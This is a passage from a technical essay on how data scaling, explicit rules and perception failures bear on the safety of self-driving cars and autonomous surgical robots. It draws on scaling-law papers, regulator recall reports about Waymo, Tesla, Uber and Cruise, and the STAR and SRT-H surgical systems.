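The result holds for a deliberately simple network with one hidden layer. In that model the correct answer to each rare case can be arbitrary, so learning one case may not help with any other. Real cases have more in common, so a network that has learned to stop for geese needs fewer examples to learn to stop for chickens. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also do not measure β for driving, so we cannot tell from their post how heavy the real tail is. They conjecture that deep networks would do even worse than their simple one because the noise compounds from layer to layer.

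A modular car whose planner learns by imitation also faces this ambiguity about which action is right. Its perception is less affected, because the question of whether an object is a pedestrian usually has one answer. Reinforcement learning can reduce the ambiguity, since a reward can credit every safe action.

### Checking the language-model evidence

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the Chinchilla scaling law for language models as evidence that real systems improve this slowly. They give its exponent as less than 0.1, so error falls no faster than T^(−0.1). With an exponent of 0.1, cutting an error from 1% to 0.01% would take 100^(1/0.1) = 10²⁰ times as much data.

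The arithmetic is right, but the exponent does not match the original paper. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The data exponent is 0.28, so making the last term 100 times smaller takes 100^(1/0.28), or about 14 million, times as much data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit with an exponent of 0.35, which would require about 470,000 times as much data.

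*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) does include an exponent near 0.1, but that exponent relates loss to computation, which grows with both model size and the amount of data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua may have had an exponent of this kind in mind.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Data to halve the error | Data to cut it a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
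| 1 | Classical rate | 2 times | 100 times |
| 0.28 | Hoffmann and colleagues' fit | 12 times | 14 million times |
| 0.25 | Mobileye's model, β = 2 | 16 times | 100 million times |
| 0.1 | Mobileye's model, β = 1.25 | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

The correction removes the most alarming number but does not refute the theory. At β = 2, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe as a moderate tail like that of natural language, their model predicts an exponent of 0.25, close to the measured 0.28. No carmaker could obtain 14 million times as much data, either.

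However, a language model's loss measures how well it predicts the next token, averaged over ordinary text, which is different from a crash rate. The loss has a floor because most sentences can continue in more than one way. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, and unlimited data would remove only 0.16 of that. A driving network trained by imitation has a similar floor wherever drivers choose differently. Its loss could fall because the network predicts lane choices better, with no effect on safety, or hardly change while the network learns to avoid a rare and fatal mistake.

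### What scaling studies of driving have found

Studies of driving networks are more relevant, although most measure how far the network's path is from a human driver's. For *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several research institutions trained an end-to-end network on up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours of driving. They report that error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 12%, and halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

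At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. On a scale where the largest error is 1, their fit for the position predicted three seconds ahead was

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

By the paper's formula, improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, by 3% about 29,000 and by 5% about 273,000. Unlimited data would improve it by only about 7%. Much of this apparent limit came from the network's size. A version with a larger image encoder reached the same error with about 3,000 hours, so a company that looked only at the smaller network's results would have been too pessimistic about what more data could achieve.

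Waymo's study used far more driving, 447,000 hours with human safety drivers in control. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks with up to 118 million parameters. The networks received the positions of road users, a map and the state of the traffic lights instead of camera images, so the study tests learned prediction and planning, not the whole end-to-end task. The loss fell as a power of the training computation, plus a constant. With ten times as much computation, the best results came from a network about four times as large, trained on nearly three times as much data.

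The best driving networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same computation, but they needed much more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that one reason is that most driving is uneventful, such as going straight. They also found that ten miles of observing other road users improved the network as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. These observations are easier to collect because a car in traffic can observe many road users at once.

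The evidence from closed-loop tests is mixed. In the simulator used by Zheng and colleagues, safety improved quickly at first but more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations, and obedience to traffic rules improved unsteadily. NVIDIA's network drove only about a kilometre of simulated motorway, with little traffic, before leaving the drivable area, and training on more than 256 hours of data did not help. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to the compounding errors of imitation learning.

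Waymo's networks, by contrast, failed in fewer simulated scenarios as training computation increased. One possible reason is that the networks did not have to interpret simulated images. But Waymo's definition of failure includes making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so waiting too long counts the same as causing a collision. None of the three studies measured failure rates near one in 100 million miles, so they cannot show whether the improvement would continue that far.

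### Collecting rare cases deliberately

Developers can reduce the amount of data required by raising p, which in Mobileye's formula is a case's share of the training data. If a case makes up 0.03% of driving and developers select recordings until it makes up 3% of the training set, the number of training examples required falls by a factor of 100², or 10,000. The fleet still has to encounter the case, but it needs a hundredth of the driving to collect enough examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can work, but criticize the strategy of simply collecting more data.

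Waymo has published a dataset built by this kind of selection. *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. If that share refers to time, a fleet would have to drive at least 40,000 hours to record 12 hours of them by chance.

Zheng and colleagues tested how such selection affects training. They picked two side-road manoeuvres that their network handled badly and gave these a larger share of a training set fixed at 2 million demonstrations. Doubling the examples of these manoeuvres cut their path error by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the examples cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. This took only hundreds or thousands of additional examples. Quadrupling the entire dataset would require 6 million more demonstrations and, by the study's general scaling law, would reduce the average error by about 23%.

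Developers can also estimate which data will help most before they collect it. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide the available clips into groups, for example by city, and run small training experiments on each. They fit the gain from adding n clips of a group as

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most the group can contribute and τ determines how quickly its benefit runs out. The method then repeatedly adds a clip from whichever group promises the largest next gain. Suppose Boston can add at most 2 points to the driving score, with τ = 200, and Las Vegas at most 4 points, with τ = 1,000. The first Boston clip is worth about 0.01 points and the first Las Vegas clip about 0.004, so the method starts with Boston. After about 180 clips, the next Boston clip is worth no more than the first from Las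 Vegas, and the method begins to draw on both.

Dimlioglu and colleagues used 42% fewer clips to match the score from training on all the data. In some comparisons, their method needed 82% less additional data than simpler ways of choosing clips. These results are good evidence that the choice of data can matter as much as the amount, but weaker evidence about the rarest dangers, because the score averages over many scenes. A very rare hazard barely affects that average, so the method will give it little priority unless developers weight it more heavily.

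Giving rare cases too much weight in training can make a network overreact. If every tenth training clip shows a child running into the road, the network may learn to brake for children who are standing safely on the pavement. To find rare cases in their recordings, developers also have to know what to look for or have software that recognises unusual recordings. They can generate missing scenes, as *OpenLongTail* (2026) does for events such as roadworks, but the usual limits of simulation apply.

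Deliberately collecting rare cases can make it easier to prove a system safe, as well as to train it. Suppose a particular hazard occurs once in a million miles. If the car handles it correctly in all of 3,000 realistic tests, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, and so less than once in a billion miles from this cause. Waiting for the same evidence on the road would take about 3 billion miles. Engineers can add up such estimates for every hazard they have listed, but they still need ordinary driving to find the hazards they missed.

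Surgical teams have fewer opportunities to collect rare cases. If a type of bleeding occurs in one operation in 1,000, recording 100 examples takes about 100,000 operations, and nobody can cause the bleeding in a patient to get more. Developers can reproduce it in animals or in tissue outside the body, but they must then show that the robot's response carries over to living patients.

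## How perception and control fail on the road

Waymo missed or mishandled several hazards in ordinary driving in 2025 and 2026, and regulators' documents often give enough detail to ask whether an explicit rule would have helped. The answer depends on the cause of the failure. The car may not have recognised an object, or may have recognised it but had no rule for it. It may have had a rule that did not take effect, because the system never judged the rule's condition to be met or because another rule outranked it. Or a person may have overruled the car. A new rule helps if none existed, but does little if the car cannot detect what the rule is about.

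Waymo does not publish which of its cars' behaviours are coded and which are learned, so in the Waymo cases below, "rule" means any behaviour the company designed the car to follow.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its visual stop signals, which include flashing red lights and a hinged stop sign called a stop arm, and stay stopped while the signals are active. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

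NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers a recall of 3,067 vehicles, gives Waymo's explanation for this kind of behaviour. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on to get out of the way because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

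The car was already yielding to the bus, so recognition was not the main problem. It had a rule to stay stopped for a school bus, but the rule against blocking priority vehicles outranked it. An engineer writing a rulebook could have ranked the school bus rule higher before any car drove, and Waymo's fix has the same effect. But it is unclear from the recall report whether the original ranking was written in code or learned by a network, and therefore whether anyone could have found the fault by reading the code.

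The case also weakens the argument that modular design lets engineers change one module and leave the rest alone. The feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles predated the August release, and Waymo says the fault appeared only when the prediction method changed. A team could have tested the new predictions for average accuracy and the yielding behaviour with correct predictions, and passed both tests without finding the fault.

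Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and linked 12 citations to the fault. By then, Austin's school district alone had documented 19 incidents. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused because it believed the software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The public documents do not give a cause for each of the 19 incidents, so some may have been unrelated to the ranking of rules.

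The violations continued after the fix, and in one of them a person made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes this incident, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus picking up students. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without hitting anyone. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

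The car was right to wait, but the agent's answer overrode that decision. A written rule could have limited the answer's effect, for example by requiring a second agent to confirm it, although two agents watching the same video might make the same mistake. The NTSB account does not explain why the agent answered "No" or determine the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and NHTSA still has to determine what caused them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging,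 but a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it, and schools were closed for part of that time.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones on the freeway. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the signs. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for ongoing construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo was less definite about the cause this time, reporting in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone.

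That "and/or" leaves the cause unclear, and the two possible causes need different fixes. If a car recognised the closed lane but moved into it to avoid something else, a higher-priority rule against crossing a line of cones would have kept it out, though engineers would still have to allow an exception for avoiding a crash. If the car did not recognise the zone, the rule would never have applied.

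Waymo's June recall addressed both. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. This is a sensible rule for an uncertain situation because the car can respond before it is sure. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

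The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, the company changed its software again to keep cars away from closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

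California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to three cars that had entered an active closure on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second freeway pause in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 19 November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Its interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

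A ban on freeways is also an explicit rule, but it is much easier for a car to follow because the car only needs to know where it is on a map and does not have to recognise a cone. However, the ban also rules out every freeway trip the car would have driven well.

Waymo had used the same kind of restriction after an incident on a flooded road. On 20 April, an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mile-per-hour speed limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) therefore rules out a simple failure to detect the water, but it does not show whether the car had no rule to stop or had one that required more certainty than it had. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were likely to flood.

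### Police hand signals and rolling roadblocks

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, concerning junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

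The car had evidently recognised the officer and had a rule about obeying. The likeliest explanation is that the rule stopped applying when the officer disappeared from view. An engineer could write it in two ways:

stay stopped while an officer is signalling "stop"

stay stopped from an officer's "stop" signal until the officer signals "go"

If a van hides the officer for two seconds, a car following the upper version may drive off, but one following the lower version waits. In temporal logic, the operator U, meaning "until", expresses the lower version:

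G( stop signal ⇒ ( standing still U go signal ) )

With this version, the car would wait forever if an officer left without waving it on. Engineers could have it contact remote staff after a set time, though the Austin case shows that this also has risks. Waymo completed its update on 6 November, but the public accounts do not describe how it changed the car's behaviour.

California's regulator also cited an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a "traffic break". In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that during a traffic break, one or more police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass and the road ahead clears. The Waymo moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

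Here the most plausible cause is that no rule covered the situation, but the public accounts don't settle this. The car might have failed to recognise the police vehicles or treated them as slow traffic. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, but guessed what the police wanted and stayed behind them. Hogan concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as rule-following. This supports the case for learning, because engineers can now write a rule against passing a police car that weaves across lanes, but officers will improvise something else. However, Waymo's system is largely learned, and it still did not infer what the police wanted.

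### Why a clear rule can have an unclear trigger

"Stop for a school bus with flashing lights" is one of the clearest traffic rules. To apply it, a car has to decide from sensor data whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. Engineers can make the detector more sensitive, but the car will then also stop when it shouldn't.

A detector that misses fewer active school-bus signals may also cause more unnecessary stops. Suppose a car meets 1,010 stopped school buses, 10 of them with active signals. A detector that misses 1% of active signals and falsely detects them on 1% of the other buses would cause about 10 correct stops and 10 unnecessary ones. A more sensitive setting might miss only 0.1% of active signals but falsely detect them on 5% of the other buses, causing 50 unnecessary stops. Across 100,000 encounters with active buses, the more sensitive setting would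 cut missed signals from 1,000 to 100. A company can ask a person about doubtful cases, as Waymo did in Austin, but then whether the car obeys the law depends on that person's answer.

Officials can avoid some of this difficulty by sending the trigger to the car as data. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can tell a manufacturer that an area is closed, and its cars must then leave or stay out (Sierra Daily News). This could work well for fires, chemical spills and planned roadworks. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones in advance. But an officer who steps into a junction to direct traffic will seldom have time to notify a manufacturer.

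A rule can also respond to what the car cannot see. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) describes how the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. A rule about pedestrians could not take effect until the child appeared, but a rule about hidden spaces could have applied earlier. If someone might step out at a distance D, the car should keep its speed v low enough that

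vt + v² / (2b) ≤ D

where t is its response time and b its braking rate. With t = 0.3 seconds and b = 8 metres per second squared, a car 10 metres from the hidden space may travel at about 10.5 metres per second, or 23 miles per hour. At 5 metres, the limit is about 15 miles per hour. The rule does not require the car to recognise a child, but it does require it to notice that the SUV is hiding part of the street. NHTSA's opening summary does not establish whether the Waymo was going too fast for the conditions. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

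### Federal investigations of Tesla

Most of Tesla's cars on the road have a human driver who must supervise, so investigators have to consider both the driver and the software. NHTSA's longest inquiry, into Tesla's older driver-assistance system, Autopilot, ended in a recall of about two million cars in December 2023 because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query into whether that remedy had worked, as it later did with Waymo and school buses. A rule that made drivers watch the road more closely might have given them time to correct the software's mistakes, though it would not have helped the software recognise anything.

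In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's more capable system, sold as Full Self-Driving, after identifying four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla relies on cameras, and all these conditions degrade a camera image. The obvious explicit rule is to slow down or hand over control when visibility is poor, but the system first has to detect that its view has deteriorated. NHTSA set out to examine whether it could do so, though opening an evaluation does not establish a defect.

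A year later, the agency opened another evaluation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, into traffic violations. It had six reports of cars that ran a red light with the system engaged and then crashed. Other complaints alleged that the car had failed to stay stopped for a red light, or had displayed the wrong signal colour on its screen. A wrong colour on the screen suggests a perception failure. If the screen shows red and the car goes anyway, the fault is more likely in planning, although the network may not use the displayed output when it steers. A separate check that blocked the car from crossing the stop line on red could have prevented that kind of violation, but only if it detected the light's colour correctly.

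NHTSA contacted Tesla in June 2025 after videos from the first days of its Austin robotaxi service appeared to show erratic driving. The agency is also still reviewing the petition about speeding in school zones. If the allegation is true, the software could be misreading the signs, misjudging when the zone is active, or giving priority to keeping up with traffic.

### Two older crashes

The best-documented perception failure happened even though the car's sensors worked. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object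 and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so she could appear to be standing still even though she had been moving steadily across the road.

The system detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had also written a rule that delayed emergency braking for one second, to avoid stopping for false alarms. The safety driver, who should have intervened, had been looking at a phone.

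The crash had several causes. The software could not classify someone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crossing, so a rule about pedestrians would not have applied to Herzberg. A rule about any object moving towards the car's path would have worked, as long as the software kept the object's history when its label changed. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and was about 110 metres away when its radar first detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 28 metres. The one-second delay shows that a written rule can be harmful even when it is clear and easy to inspect.

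An explicitly programmed response also made a crash worse in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, as its engineers had designed it to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent found in a technical review that the car had misclassified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian.

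The pull-over rule made sense for a minor side impact in a busy lane, but the car applied it wrongly because it had misidentified what it hit. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them stay still after more kinds of collision. This is safer for a person under the car, but it could leave the vehicle stopped in fast traffic. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

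### Altered signs, reflective clothing and bad weather

A network can misclassify an image that looks normal to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained one reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel x by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an attacker changes each pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by

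ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an attacker changes every pixel in an image by ε = 0.02, each in the direction that lowers a linear classifier's score, the score falls by 2 when there are 10,000 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.01. With 100 pixels, it would fall by only 0.02. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a different answer. Deep networks are more complicated, but they behave enough like linear classifiers for similar attacks to work.

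Attackers on a road can alter the objects a car sees, though they cannot edit its images. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The network they targeted misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car. That network was a research classifier, and a production system can use more than one frame to decide.

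Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested sign recognition in commercial cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some published attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but most were much less successful than earlier studies had suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every frame. If it hides the sign in 85% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of 30 frames is

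0.85³⁰ ≈ 0.8%

Successive frames look alike, so the real chance would be higher. But memory also means that an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there may need to fool it only briefly.

Perception can fail without an attacker. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in three 2023 car models (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The cars drove at 25 miles per hour in the dark toward a dummy crossing the road, whose clothing changed between runs. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda often failed to slow when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing, which are meant to make people easier to see.

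The test covered driver-assistance features, which are simpler than a robotaxi's perception system, so the percentages do not carry over to robotaxis. It still shows that a sensible-looking change can make an object harder for a detector to handle. Rules cannot easily compensate for this, because the feature's whole purpose was already to brake for pedestrians, presumably including those wearing reflective strips.

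Weather affects each sensor differently. Glare washes out a camera image, and snow can cover lane markings. Rain, fog and dust scatter lidar's laser light, which can weaken the returns from real objects or create false ones. Radar penetrates these conditions better, but its image is too coarse to distinguish many objects. For a car trained mostly in clear weather, these conditions cause a distribution shift as well as worse data.

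### What extra sensors can fix

Combining sensors helps most when they have different weaknesses. In the glare of the Tesla crashes, lidar or radar could still have measured the distance to a person the camera could not see. Like the radar check on TFv6, these sensors could also reveal a solid object that no detector recognises.

The car then has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. One way is to update the odds that an obstacle is present:

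new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the radar signal is with an obstacle than without one. Suppose the camera system estimates a 10% chance of an obstacle, or odds of 1 to 9. If the radar signal is 20 times more probable with an obstacle, the odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. Near a metal bridge or sign, harmless objects can produce similar signals, so the ratio is lower. If it is 2, the probability rises to only about 18%. Someone still has to decide whether a car should brake at 18%, since an unnecessary stop on a motorway is also dangerous.

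More sensors do not guarantee a better result. In the reflective-clothing test, the Subaru did better with a pair of cameras than the Honda and the Mazda did with a camera and radar. How a system processes its data can matter more than how many kinds of sensor it has. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, but its software discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier positions, which would have shown where she was going.

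Waymo's cars also carry all three kinds of sensor. In the closed-lane cases, better measurements might have helped if the cars had failed to detect the cones, but lidar can locate every cone to within centimetres without showing which side is open to traffic. Another sensor would not have changed the ranking that sent cars past stopped school buses, or corrected the "No" from the remote agent in Michigan.

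## Surgery: what robots do alone and which limits are written for them

A surgeon can supervise a robot more closely than Waymo's remote staff can supervise a car, because the surgeon is in the room, the instruments move slowly, and the robot can often wait for permission before its next step. In most other respects, surgery is harder to automate than driving. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares anatomy to the road and everything around it, the instrument to the car, and surgical technique to driving style, and attributes most of the difficulty to anatomy. Organs vary between patients, resemble one another, move with breathing and digestion, and change shape when an instrument touches them.

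Demonstrations are also scarce. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, while the gallbladder robot described below learned from about 20 hours of recordings. A surgical policy needs video and a record of how the instruments moved. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulations and robot manufacturers often prevent researchers from collecting movement records in hospitals. Many other operations leave only video because surgeons use hand-held instruments, which don't record their movements. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a US sample from 2012 to 2019 in which surgeons did about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with such instruments.

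### STAR: a written plan for each stitch

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) built it as a modular pipeline, described in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. People first tag the corners of the tissue with fluorescent markers that a near-infrared camera can detect through blood. A second camera measures the shape of the surface. The software uses these measurements to draw two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners. It replaces any plan in which the tool would collide with tissue, and the operator chooses between the usable plans.

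After each stitch, STAR measures the tissue again. If the tissue has moved more than 3 mm from its position in the plan, the software prompts the operator to start a new plan. Each stitch also has an explicit target, 3 mm from the previous stitch and 3 mm from the edge. One component is learned. It is a small network that uses the markers' motion to classify whether the tissue has stopped moving between breaths, so that STAR sews only when the tissue is still. The network was correct about 90% of the time on images from live pigs.

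Saeidi and colleagues compared STAR with four surgeons on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. The surgeons sewed by hand and with a da Vinci, a robot they steered from a console.

| | STAR | Surgeons with da Vinci | Surgeons by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra needle attempts per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 32 minutes | 51 minutes |

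STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt. For the others, the operator stopped the robot, moved the tool about 3 mm and restarted it. These results suit an explicit design, because engineers can state the goal of even spacing as a number.

In four live pigs, the share of stitches placed correctly on the first attempt fell to 66%, and some corrections exceeded 8 mm. The operator also had to approve every firing of the needle. The operations took 62 minutes on average, versus 26 for the one pig that a surgeon sewed by hand.

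Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making a leak-free join, but their pressure tests a week after surgery only weakly support this. Two of STAR's four joins and the surgeon's join held 1.2 pounds per square inch, the highest pressure tested. STAR's other two failed at 0.23 and 0.12. Only one pig had a hand-sewn join for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the robot's technique caused the failures.

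### SRT-H: steps in words, movements by imitation

Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University worked on both STAR and a learned successor, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H). According to The Robot Report, Krieger compared programming STAR to teaching a robot to drive a carefully mapped route, and SRT-H to teaching it to navigate "any road, in any condition".

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the system to one phase of gallbladder removal. A bile duct and an artery lead to the gallbladder. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on each of these tubes, and cuts both. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a high-level network takes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and outputs the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also flags whether the robot needs to correct itself and, if so, outputs a correction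 such as "move right arm to the right". A low-level network takes either the step or the correction, along with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) calls this a "hierarchical end-to-end approach". It also resembles a modular system with two learned modules. The sentence passed between the networks is an intermediate representation that a surgeon can read or replace with a spoken command.

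*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot through about 13,200 ordinary demonstrations and 5,200 recovery demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. In a recovery demonstration, the assistant deliberately put an instrument in a bad position and then showed how to get back on course. These demonstrations address compounding error by giving the policy examples of the situations its own mistakes will lead to. To record so many demonstrations on so few organs, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed, making a real cut only in the last repetition.

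SRT-H then completed all 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders it had not been trained on. It corrected its own mistakes along the way, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*. In one video on the project page, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once until the high-level network redirects it to one. In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H moved its instruments less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Neither clipped or cut anything in that comparison, so that both could work on the same tissue.

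Recovery seems to have been essential. On recorded images, the high-level network chose the right next step 97% of the time. If it had made one choice per step, and every wrong choice had ruined the operation, the success rate would have been

0.97¹⁷ ≈ 60%

and the chance of eight successes in a row would have been under 2%. The network was also weaker at choosing corrections, where it picked the right one of 18 only 70% of the time. Since it chooses again every three seconds, it can often replace a bad instruction before the robot does any harm.

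Kim and colleagues also tested four reduced versions of the system, each without one part: the corrective instructions, the cameras on the instruments, the high-level network's extra training on the robot's own runs, or the division into two levels. They found that the two-level design made the robot better at recovering from bad positions. This is evidence that a readable intermediate step helps, and it comes from a team that had good reason to use a single network if that worked as well.

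### What eight successes can show

As noted earlier, eight successes out of eight still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 31%. Counting steps instead of operations makes the result look stronger without changing it. The robot completed 8 × 17 = 136 steps, so if each step has the same independent chance of failure p,

(1 − p)¹³⁶ = 0.05

p ≈ 2.2%

But a robot that fails in 2.2% of steps fails in about 31% of operations, because each operation has 17 of them.

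Even this limit applies only to organs like those tested. When Hansen and colleagues collected the training data, they excluded about 10% of the gallbladders because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, the results do not cover such cases, which surgeons also have to treat.

### The parts of the goal that people supplied

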